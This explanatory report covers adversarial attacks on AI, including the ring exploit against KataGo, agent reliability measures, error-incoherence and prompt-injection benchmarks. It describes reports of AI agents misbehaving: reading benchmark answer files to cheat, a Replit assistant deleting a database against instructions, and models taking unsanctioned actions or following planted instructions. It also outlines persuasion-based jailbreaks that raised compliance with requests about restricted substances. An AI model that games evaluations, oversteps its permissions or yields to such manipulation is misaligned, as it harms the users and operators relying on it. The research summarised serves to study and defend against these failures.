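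Even with the 2024 model, changes that people would barely notice turn about a third of correct answers into wrong ones. That failure rate might be acceptable in a photo-sorting app, but not in an airport scanner if smugglers could alter its images.

The problem extends beyond photos. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied a network that identifies errors in a quantum computer from a pattern of measurements. An attacking program learned which measurements to alter and succeeded 91.2% of the time. Adversarial training reduced this to 16.2%, and accuracy on unaltered data fell from about 96% to 94.5%. The researchers then let the attacking program learn again. Attacking the old weak point no longer worked, but the program found another elsewhere in the pattern.

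### Beating superhuman Go programs

A system that plans ahead might notice that something is wrong when a classifier, which answers at once, would not. The board game Go is a good test of this because the best programs are far stronger than any person and consider thousands of continuations before each move. A Go program has some agency in the functional sense, since it chooses moves over a whole game in order to win, though it has nothing like a picture of itself. Testing it can therefore show whether great skill and planning protect a system, but not whether systems without agency are vulnerable.

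*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, but the researchers trained their attacking program on games against a frozen copy of KataGo and rewarded it for beating that one opponent. The attacker could look up how KataGo's network would respond to any position, but could not see its parameters. It began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

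The first attacker exploited the rules by getting KataGo to pass when passing ended the game and KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead, after using 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's training. When the researchers blocked the trick by forbidding KataGo to pass too early, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

They trained a second attacker against this protected version. It leads KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often one move before. This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo using 4,096 steps of search per move. That much search makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million steps, which can take more than an hour per move, KataGo still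 lost 72% of 50 games.

The attacker plays Go badly enough that human amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from its games and won more than 90% of the time against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without help from a computer. Average skill is therefore a poor guide to worst-case skill. KataGo earned its rating against opponents who were trying to play well and seldom led it into the positions it misjudges.

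KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings. The old attacker then won almost no games. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the new version, it won 47% of games with a slightly different ring.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, an attacker learned to beat KataGo and KataGo learned to beat the attacker, over nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of network, which combines information from neighbouring points on the board, with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. The table shows how new attackers did against each defence. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, the research institute FAR.AI's summary of the work.

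| Go program | Search steps per move | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo with practice positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same version | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo with practice positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers had different amounts of training, so the rates can't be used to rank the defences. Every defence worked against the attacks it was prepared for but failed against a new one. Nearly all the new attacks used a ring of some kind. People can easily defend against all these rings once someone has explained the idea, but KataGo seems to have learned about particular rings and not the general idea.

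The defences did make the program harder to attack. After the nine rounds, a new attacker that had used less than 5% as much computation as the defended program won 81% of games at 512 search steps but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a much larger variety of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. They also suggest letting the program keep learning while someone attacks it, much as Wiener's board-game programs could learn to counter an opponent's trick.

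### What agency might add

A system can be exploited without having agency. Image classifiers have no goals or self-image for an attacker to exploit or distort, but attackers can reliably fool them. Someone could still argue that only agents can be *manipulated*, in the narrow sense that involves beliefs and goals, but that distinction would not make an airport any safer if its scanner missed a pistol.

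Systems without agency can be exploited, but agency could still add new weaknesses to the ones that classifiers already have. An AI agent that looks at a screen can have the same weaknesses as an image classifier. Foerster and colleagues showed this by altering pixels in an advertisement, which made an agent click in the wrong place. The agent's ability to act also made the mistake more serious, since a classifier would only have returned a wrong label. Language models can be exploited in a comparable way through the text they read.

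The Go results suggest that planning, which is part of agency, can also make a system harder to exploit. The more KataGo looked ahead, the less often the attackers won, although no amount of lookahead tested made it safe. But these experiments varied only the amount of planning, in a program whose goal nobody could change by talking to it. To find out whether agency makes a system easier to exploit overall, researchers would have to compare systems that differ in agency but are otherwise as similar as possible.

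## Does reliability improve as models become more capable?

KataGo could beat any person at Go and still lose to an amateur's trick. But most failures of AI systems involve no attacker. An AI customer service agent may refund the wrong amount because it misread a table. If such mistakes disappear as models become more capable, a company can wait for a better model; otherwise, it has to build limits around the models it has.

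Zhou and colleagues answered no in a 2024 *Nature* paper, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. Models have become far more capable since then, and many now work as agents. The most detailed measurements of such agents come from Princeton University, where Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

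### The Princeton tests

The agents worked on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that may require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where an agent talks to customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. Rabanser and colleagues used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

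Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at a rate of 20%, and changed details such as date formats and the order of data fields. From the results they calculated twelve measures:

| Group | What the measures cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost the same |
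| Robustness | How much of the agent's accuracy survives faulty tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines the two |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

The robustness measures are ratios, so an agent that completes 60% of tasks normally and 54% with faulty tools scores 0.54/0.60 = 0.9. The overall reliability score is the plain average of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster. They did not test adversarial attacks, so their results apply to accidents but not to abuse.

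The researchers had to stop the agents from cheating. The agents could open a file containing GAIA's answers, and in many cases an agent went straight to a website with a copy of the benchmark. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the study's results online, the researchers closed these loopholes for the final version.

### Accuracy against reliability

The next table sorts the tracker's 15 agents by accuracy into three groups of five and gives the average scores of each group.

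| | Least accurate five | Middle five | Most accurate five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| Overall reliability | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Same outcome on repeated attempts | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Robustness | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Confidence matches success rate | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Confidence separates successes from failures | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Share of tasks without a violation | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

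More accurate agents are therefore more reliable overall, but Rabanser and colleagues emphasise how slowly reliability has improved. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily, while reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

Accuracy and reliability scores are hard to compare directly. Robustness makes up a third of the overall reliability score, and it had almost no room to rise because even the least accurate agents scored 0.90 on it. Another way to compare accuracy and reliability is by how much closer each came to a perfect score. Between the least and most accurate groups, the share of failed tasks fell by about two-thirds, from 67% to 23%, while the gap between the reliability score and a perfect 1 shrank by about 44%, from 0.27 to 0.15. By this measure, reliability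 still improved less than accuracy, but the difference is smaller than the raw scores suggest.

The overall score also depends on the choice to weight its parts equally. A reviewer on PREreview, a site where researchers comment on preprints, objected that a bank and a research assistant would need different weights. The reviewer also asked whether some of the twelve measures overlap, in which case the average would count the same quality twice. Looking at the measures separately avoids both problems, and their trends are very different.

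### Consistency

Suppose an agent attempts the same task several times, and *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. The Princeton score for outcome consistency on that task is

(2*p* − 1)².

An agent that succeeds half the time scores (2 × 0.5 − 1)² = 0, the lowest possible score. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time scores 0.6² = 0.36, and one that always succeeds scores 1. An agent that never succeeds also scores 1, because (−1)² = 1, so a high score shows only that the agent succeeds or fails consistently.

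With only five attempts per task, the score slightly overstates how consistent inconsistent agents are. An agent with a 50% chance of success can't succeed exactly two and a half times, so its average score would be 0.2 instead of 0. An early version of the study had a more serious problem, because its formula gave zero to every task with mixed results. Four successes out of five therefore counted as no more consistent than three. Readers noticed the mistake, and the final version uses the formula above.

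Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models vary more from one attempt to the next because they can solve a problem in more ways. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, which fits this explanation.

The formula may explain part of the pattern. The tracker's least accurate agent completes only 16.7% of tasks, yet its outcome consistency of 0.80 is the fifth highest of the 15, presumably because it fails most tasks every time. The middle group in the table scores lowest, as one would expect of agents that succeed at the same task on some attempts and fail on others. An agent can therefore become less consistent as its accuracy rises from low to middling, then more consistent as it comes to complete nearly every task.

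A company usually wants consistent success, and some later studies measured it by counting the tasks an agent completes on every attempt. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 507 simulated business tasks, such as processing a refund or updating an insurance claim. Each model attempted every task 20 times.

| Model | Average success rate | Tasks completed all 20 times |
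|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

If Claude Opus 5 had the same 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would have about a 0.03% chance (0.665<sup>20</sup>) of completing a given task 20 times in a row. It did so on nearly half the tasks. Its failures were therefore concentrated in the other half, where it succeeded about 36% of the time on average. A company that has tested it this thoroughly can give it the tasks it completed every time and leave the rest to people.

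Qwen3.8-27B is much harder to use this way. It completed 89.4% of the tasks at least once but only 10.9% every time, so it was inconsistent on nearly four-fifths of them. The three models' average success rates differ by 15 percentage points, while the shares of tasks they always complete differ by 37. Here the more capable model had a larger advantage in reliability than in average success.

Among the strongest models, the one that succeeds more often overall can be less consistent. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested agents on programming tasks in software that was new to them, with five runs per task. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks in 26.6% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 23.4%. Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks and Astra on 36, but Astra earned them on all five runs for 15 tasks and Opus 5.5 for only nine. A programmer who can check several attempts and keep the best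 would prefer Opus 5.5, while one who gets a single attempt might prefer Astra.

Other tests also show that results often change between attempts and that some models are much less consistent than others. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), coding agents attempted each task three times. They completed two to three times as many tasks at least once as they did on every attempt. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks under the same conditions and found that the share of tasks with varying results ranged from 18% to 46%, depending on the model.

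Faults can also make an agent less consistent without making it look much less capable. *Claw-Eval* (2026) caused up to 60% of agents' tool calls to fail or stall. The share of tasks completed at least once in three attempts hardly changed, but the share completed all three times fell sharply. Gemini 3.1 Pro started with a higher score than GLM-5-Turbo but lost nearly twice as much. The Princeton robustness scores might have been lower with faults this frequent.

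On this evidence, the best models of 2026 can reliably do more tasks than weaker ones, but when two models are about equally capable, accuracy is a poor guide to which is more consistent.

### Small errors over long tasks

Capable models take on longer jobs, which give them more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a job has 100 steps, the agent gets each step right with a probability of 99%, and one mistake ruins the job. If the mistakes are independent of one another, the agent completes the job with a probability of

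0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.37.

An agent that looks almost perfect on single steps therefore fails nearly two jobs in three. The same calculation gives these success rates for other cases:

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Raising a model's success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% would barely show up in a test of single steps, but it raises the success rate on 100-step jobs from 37% to 90%. Models can therefore improve greatly on long jobs even when their scores on easy tests rise slowly.

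In *New Paper*, a blog post about their study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that an agent working alone in high-stakes settings needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before its reliability stops being a separate concern. They doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach this. They expect going from 99% to 99.9% reliability to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%, so they don't extend the current trend in a straight line, which would reach 100% in about three years.

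The calculation is too pessimistic if the agent notices and repairs its mistakes. If it catches nine mistakes in ten before they do damage, its effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and its success rate over 100 steps rises to 90%. To repair a mistake, the agent needs a sign that something has gone wrong and a way to undo it. When a program crashes, the agent can tell that something is wrong and rewrite the code. But if it emails a customer the wrong price, it may never find out, and it can't take the email back.

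Independence also fails when mistakes have a common cause. An agent might do 99 jobs out of 100 perfectly and get every step of the remaining job wrong because it has the wrong password. It would still succeed on 99% of steps, but it would complete 99% of its jobs instead of 37%.

Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), who work for the software company Postman, compared the calculation with real results in *APIFlow-Bench*. They tested 19 models on jobs that require requests to simulated online services. The models passed 93% of individual subtasks and 61% of chains of 20 subtasks. The chain pass rate rises to 74% without the chains that no model passed, some of which may have had unclear instructions. Multiplying the subtask pass rates gives a figure 33 percentage points lower than the observed rate.

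The result shows that mistakes in these chains don't multiply as independent errors would, but it doesn't show that the agents repaired them. An agent could often finish a chain without redoing every subtask, because only some subtasks depended on earlier ones. On the chains that at least one model passed, the agent did the work correctly in 77% of failing runs and went wrong only in delivering the final answer. A program that checks the answer's form might catch many of these errors.

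### Bias and variance

When an agent fails, its owner needs to know whether it would fail the same way again. Testing can find failures that repeat, while running the agent several times and comparing the results may expose those that don't. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a model's error is of each kind.

They used a standard statistical formula:

error = bias² + variance.

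Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how far its answers scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / error.

Suppose a model reads a cheque for £100. If it reads £110 every time, its bias is 10, its error is 10² = 100 and its variance is zero, so its error-incoherence is 0%. If it reads £90 half the time and £110 the other half, its average is correct and its whole error of 100 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 100%. If it reads £100 half the time and £120 the other half, its average is £110, so squared bias and variance contribute 100 each and its error-incoherence is 50%.

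Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included difficult science questions, general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about a model's own attitudes, such as its wish to survive. For multiple-choice questions they used a version of the formula for probabilities, and for software they recorded which automated tests the model's code passed.

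Their most consistent finding was that, on every kind of task, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median amount of reasoning. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but had markedly higher error-incoherence. Telling a model to reason for longer, however, improved accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence for most models.

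Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions, while on the hardest ones error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The larger of these models reduced bias faster than variance, meaning they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it consistently.

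In theory, averaging *E* independent answers divides the variance by *E* and leaves the bias unchanged. An experiment that averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini confirmed this. An agent that acts in the world can seldom use the method directly, because many actions, such as sending an email, can't be averaged.

In the summary they published with the paper, Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They make an exception for bad goals that training rewards, which they think deserve relatively more attention.

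### Disputes over error-incoherence

Critics of the paper object above all that a ratio can rise while a model gets better in every respect. Compare two models:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Total error | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Error from bias | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Error from variance | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Error-incoherence | 25% | 80% |
| Total error after averaging four answers | 0.325 | 0.02 |

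The stronger model has more than three times the error-incoherence of the weaker one, but its error is one-eighth as large and its outputs vary less. Anyone who took its 80% error-incoherence as a sign of erratic behaviour would choose the wrong model. A program that always gives the same wrong answer is perfectly coherent by this measure.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replied that the measure deliberately separates the kind of error from the amount. He argued that AI companies already work hard to reduce total error, and he wanted to know what the remaining failures would look like. He would rather have a model whose errors are mostly variance, because if it pursued a wrong goal, the goal would differ between copies and change over time. He also conceded that parts of the original summary were sloppy. The revised summary specifies that the measure concerns only the make-up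 of errors.

Both sides can be right, because the variance and the ratio serve different purposes. A bank that wants to know how often two readings of a cheque will disagree needs the variance itself, 0.10 or 0.04. The ratio is useful for deciding what to do about the errors. Averaging four answers removes 60% of the stronger model's error but only 19% of the weaker model's, because most of the weaker model's error is bias, which averaging does not reduce.

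Critics also doubt that long reasoning *causes* incoherence. Models make more slips on harder questions, and nothing suggests that their wrong goals, if they have any, become stronger there, so the share of error from variance should rise anyway. Comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question answers part of this objection. But a short chain of plausible reasoning may reach only one or two of the possible answers, while a long one can reach all of them. Longer attempts would then scatter more because of how the question is built, whichever model attempted it. Sohl-Dickstein maintains that the link with length is extremely robust. That is true of the correlation, and owners can use it as a warning sign even if nobody knows the cause.

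Another objection is that the measure combines failures with different remedies. An agent told at the start of a long job never to delete customer records might still delete one because it lost track of the instruction, never checked what a file contained, or gave another instruction priority. Each of these failures adds to the variance if it happens on some attempts and not others. One critic proposed testing for the first cause by repeating the instruction just before the risky decision. If the deletions stop, the agent had lost track of the instruction, and better reminders would help more than new training in values.

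Randomness can also be useful. An inspector who decides at random each morning whether to visit a haulage firm acts differently from day to day, but always with the goal of keeping the visits unpredictable. An AI system with that job would look incoherent to anyone who compared its choices with a fixed timetable. Most of the tasks Hägele and colleagues chose have fixed right answers, so this problem hardly affects their results, but it limits how far the results apply to agents that face opponents.

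The experiments date from the summer of 2025, and evidence from 2026 is mixed. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents business problems to analyse in several stages and found that failures on one type of task recurred across attempts. Of 13 agents, 11 did not get any task of this type right three times in a row. The ExploitGym agents that attacked Hugging Face kept up a shared effort for days, which is hard to describe as random. However, they were trying to get a passing score, so they may fall under the exception that Hägele and colleagues made for goals that training rewards. They also exchanged messages, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had acted alone.

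### Foreseeing failure

The owner of an agent mainly needs a warning when the agent is about to fail, whatever the theoretical limits on predicting its actions. After each task, Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent to rate from 0 to 100 how confident it was that it had succeeded. They then measured two things that are easy to confuse.

Calibration is the match between confidence and success rate. An agent that succeeds on 70 tasks out of 100 and reports 70% confidence on every task is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which 30 tasks it failed. Discrimination means giving higher confidence to successes than to failures. Rabanser and colleagues measure it by taking every pair of one success and one failure and calculating the share of pairs in which the success had the higher confidence. Guessing would score about 0.5, and perfect discrimination scores 1.

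Calibration has improved a lot, as the table of the three groups shows, although the agents remained overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination has improved much less. It has generally risen on τ-bench, but on GAIA it has stagnated, and it has worsened for some of the newest models. The most accurate agent on the tracker, at 80.0%, has a discrimination score of only 0.54, which is hardly better than guessing, while an agent with an accuracy of 74.6% scores 0.75.

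The combined measure can hide this weakness. It is 1 minus the Brier score, a penalty for bad forecasts that *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* also uses. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time and always forecasts an 80% chance of success has an average penalty of 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16, so it scores 0.84. The most accurate agent scores 0.81. It would have scored higher by forecasting its average success rate for every task. Part of the apparent progress in predictability therefore comes from higher accuracy alone.

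If a model's confidence doesn't distinguish the tasks it will fail from those it will complete, it is hard to have an agent refuse the tasks it will probably fail. On τ-bench, most models' confidence was no better than chance at making this distinction, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. On GAIA, most models had some ability to make it. The τ-bench result is more worrying because the benchmark covers customer service, where a company would want an agent to know when to call a manager.

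The reviewer on PREreview pointed out that a model's stated confidence can change with the wording of the question. Rabanser and colleagues used stated confidence because people who rent a model through a standard commercial service can't inspect its internal probabilities. An outside assessor trained on the agent's past results, or an owner with 20 test runs of each task, might predict failures better than the agent does. The Princeton results show only that the agents themselves have become much better at estimating how often they fail, but little better at recognising when they fail.

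### How serious the failures are

An agent that fails harmlessly may be acceptable even if nobody can foresee the failures. Rabanser and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, read the records of each agent's work and look for broken rules, such as charging the wrong amount or opening a customer's account without checking who was asking. It rated each violation as low, medium or high in severity, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The safety score is

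1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations).

Newer and more capable models broke the rules less often. Agents in the tracker's least accurate group broke a rule in about 15% of tasks, compared with about 3% in the most accurate group. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation on τ-bench.

Greater capability has mainly made violations rarer, and it has not clearly made them less serious. Their average severity was 0.46 in the least accurate group, 0.51 in the middle group and 0.39 in the most accurate. The figures for capable agents are based on few violations, and all the figures depend on GPT-4o's judgement, whose accuracy the PREreview reviewer questioned.

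An agent that causes a few disasters can get the same score as one that makes many small slips. A low-severity violation in 10% of tasks gives a score of 1 − 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.975. A high-severity violation in 2.5% of tasks gives the same score, but few companies would think the two agents equally safe. Rare disasters are also hard to find by testing. The 26 airline tasks with five attempts each make 130 runs, and even if the runs were independent, a disaster with a 1% chance per run would have a 27% chance of never appearing (0.99<sup>130</sup>). Aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours.

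The damage from a violation also depends on which permissions the owner gives the agent. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a working database despite instructions not to. The assistant could do this only because its permissions allowed it to delete databases.

Capable agents tend to get wider permissions, which can cancel the benefit of fewer violations. Suppose an older agent makes a wrong refund in 15% of cases, and its software limits each refund to £50. The average loss is at most 0.15 × £50 = £7.50 per case. The company replaces it with an agent that errs in only 3% of cases and, trusting it more, raises the limit to £1,000. The average loss can now reach 0.03 × £1,000 = £30 per case, four times the previous maximum. A low violation rate on one set of tasks may also not carry over to new tasks, as AISI found when GPT-6 Astra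 took unsanctioned actions in AISI's simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A company that raises an agent's limits should therefore test it again with the new permissions.

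## Are more capable models harder to manipulate?

An AI customer service agent that rarely gives a wrong refund by accident may still be easy to talk into giving one. The Princeton tests did not include attempts to do this.

According to the manipulability argument, agents become easier to manipulate as they gain agency and self-awareness, because a liar can exploit each new belief or goal. By contrast, OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that it expects a "maximally intelligent AI model" to resist social engineering (the kind of tricks fraudsters use on people) better than a human agent can. It added that using such a model would not always be feasible or worth the cost.

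OpenAI also described how attacks had changed. Early attackers could add a direct command to a web page, and models that read the page often obeyed. Smarter models obeyed these commands less often, so attackers began to use more believable stories. This fits both predictions. A model that understands more can recognise a crude command as out of place, but it can also be misled by stories that a weaker model wouldn't understand.

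To test the predictions properly, researchers would need models that differ in capability and little else. Developers often change a model's training against attacks while making it more capable, so most measurements compare whole products.

### Persuasion techniques that work on people

The psychologist Robert Cialdini groups methods of persuasion into seven principles, such as appealing to authority. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), which Cialdini co-authored, tested all seven in 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The researchers asked the model either to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted substance, both of which it normally resists. For each principle, they compared a request that used it with a similar request that did not. The model complied 33.3% of the time without persuasion and 72.0% of the time with it.

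In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, the same group (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) then tested three newer models that reason before they answer: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. They asked only about regulated substances, six in all, and ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and version, 126,000 in total. Another model rated the answers, and its ratings agreed fairly well with those of two people. Compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%.

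| Principle | What the message appeals to | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Consistency with a smaller request already granted | 47% | 83% |
| Unity | A shared identity, such as family | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof | What other people do | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | The standing of an expert | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity | Limited time | 54% | 63% |
| Liking | Praise | 19% | 26% |
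| Reciprocity | A favour to return | 24% | 31% |

Every principle raised compliance in every model, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. The size of each effect depended heavily on how the researchers worded the message, so the table isn't a general ranking of the principles.

Persuasion raised compliance by about 39 percentage points in the 2025 study and 16 in the 2026 study. Meincke and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are more resistant, though not consistently. But the studies used different models and different requests, and the insult in the earlier study was an easier request. For the later study, the researchers chose substances that models sometimes explained and sometimes refused to explain. This made any effect of persuasion easier to detect, but 35% and 51% are therefore not typical compliance rates for dangerous requests. All three models were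 also among their makers' smaller ones, so the largest models might respond differently.

The models sometimes recognised a tactic in their reasoning, and one noted that the user was trying to "butter me up". People also become harder to persuade once they notice a technique, and persuaders respond by being subtler. Understanding therefore gave these models some defence, as OpenAI would expect. Meincke and colleagues suggest that the remaining weakness comes from processes outside the models' explicit reasoning. Their experiment can't establish this, because they never tested the models with reasoning turned off.

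They suspect that models learned to yield from human text, in which people defer to experts and return favours, and from human raters who rewarded polite, cooperative answers. This explanation fits the sceptics' view that models imitate people without having any agency. It also means that models that imitate people better could pick up more of the habits that make people easy to persuade.

### Attack rates in new models

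In these experiments the user was the attacker. Security researchers call it a jailbreak when a user gets a model to break its developer's rules. With prompt injection, the user is usually the victim, and the attacker is whoever wrote the email or web page that the model reads.

The security company Gray Swan ran a public competition in which 464 people attempted 272,000 prompt injections against agents running on 13 models. Participants also had to keep the agent's final answer from revealing the attack. About 3.2% of the attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no model resisted every attempt.

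Gray Swan then built a benchmark with AISI, AISI's US counterpart, and several AI developers. It has 28 new scenarios and 1,130 human-written attacks that worked on more than one model. Anthropic reports results on it in the system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the company's tests of the model. The table shows how likely an attacker was to succeed at least once in 15 attempts.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts | Extra safeguards |
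|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | Off |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | Off |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | Off |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Off |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | Possibly on |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | Possibly on |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | Possibly on |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | Possibly on |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | Possibly on |

Opus 5 was less than half as vulnerable as Opus 4.8, but GPT-5.6 Sol was hardly less vulnerable than GPT-5.5, so a newer model is not always much harder to manipulate.

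Whether the more capable version of GPT-5.6 was harder to manipulate depended on who attacked it. Sol, the most capable of the three versions, was the hardest to attack in other tests, which seems to support OpenAI's prediction, but OpenAI's own tests ranked the versions in the opposite order. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that attacks hidden in outside material succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. The attacker in those tests was GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to find weaknesses.

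OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, did much better. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a failure rate of 0.21% against GPT-Red's hidden instructions, an eighteenth of Sol's. On a larger Gray Swan set of 1,810 attacks, the chance of a success within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra, with safeguards on.

These two comparisons measure different things, since one is per query and the other is over 15 attempts. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models, so Astra may have improved most against the kind of attack it was trained on. KataGo similarly learned to stop particular rings and then lost to new ones. Astra's 8.5% is not comparable with Opus 5's 2.0% because the two figures come from different sets of attacks. Sol scored 20.0% on the smaller set and 27.0% on the larger one, so the larger set was probably harder.

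Fixed sets of attacks can also make new models look more resistant than they are. OpenAI used attacking models to write its fixed jailbreak tests, aiming to defeat earlier models, and says lower scores for GPT-5.5 and Sol were to be expected. For cyber jailbreaks, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. Astra also did better than earlier models against attackers that adapted during a conversation and that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which is better evidence of a general improvement.

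One of OpenAI's tests is relevant to the danger, raised by METR's investigation, that an outsider could recruit agents by posting messages. OpenAI gave agents a browsing task and left a simulated message board where they could find it. The board contained instructions, such as to disclose private information. Sol used the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%, while Astra used it in 27% and never followed the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so Sol's rate is probably much higher than it would be in ordinary use.

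All these tests ran only on models, so they can show whether a new model is harder to fool than an old one, but not whether either is harder to fool than a human agent.

### Capability and reasoning

Anthropic also tested its models against attackers who could adapt. In coding and computer-use tasks, the attacker was Shade, a Gray Swan tool that learns from its failures. It had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 computer-use scenarios. In web browsing, professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, had ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded with reasoning on and extra safeguards off.

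| Model | Coding | Computer use | Web browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 describes the Opus and Mythos classes as more capable, which makes Sonnet 5 the least capable type of model in the table. Yet browser attacks succeeded about 32 times as often against Mythos 5 as against Sonnet 5. Mythos 5 was more resistant in computer use and on the Gray Swan benchmark. If capability determined resistance, one of the two models would have been more resistant in every test. Differences in training are a more likely explanation, although the figures don't show what those differences are.

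The system card also allows a cleaner comparison, because Anthropic tested some models both with and without reasoning. Reasoning helped Opus 4.8 resist attacks in coding, where 7.03% succeeded with it and 17.44% without. In the browser, reasoning seems to have made the model more vulnerable, with 31.5% of attacks succeeding with it and 17.8% without. The differences were small for Opus 5. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to notice an attack, but apparently also more chances to conclude that it should comply.

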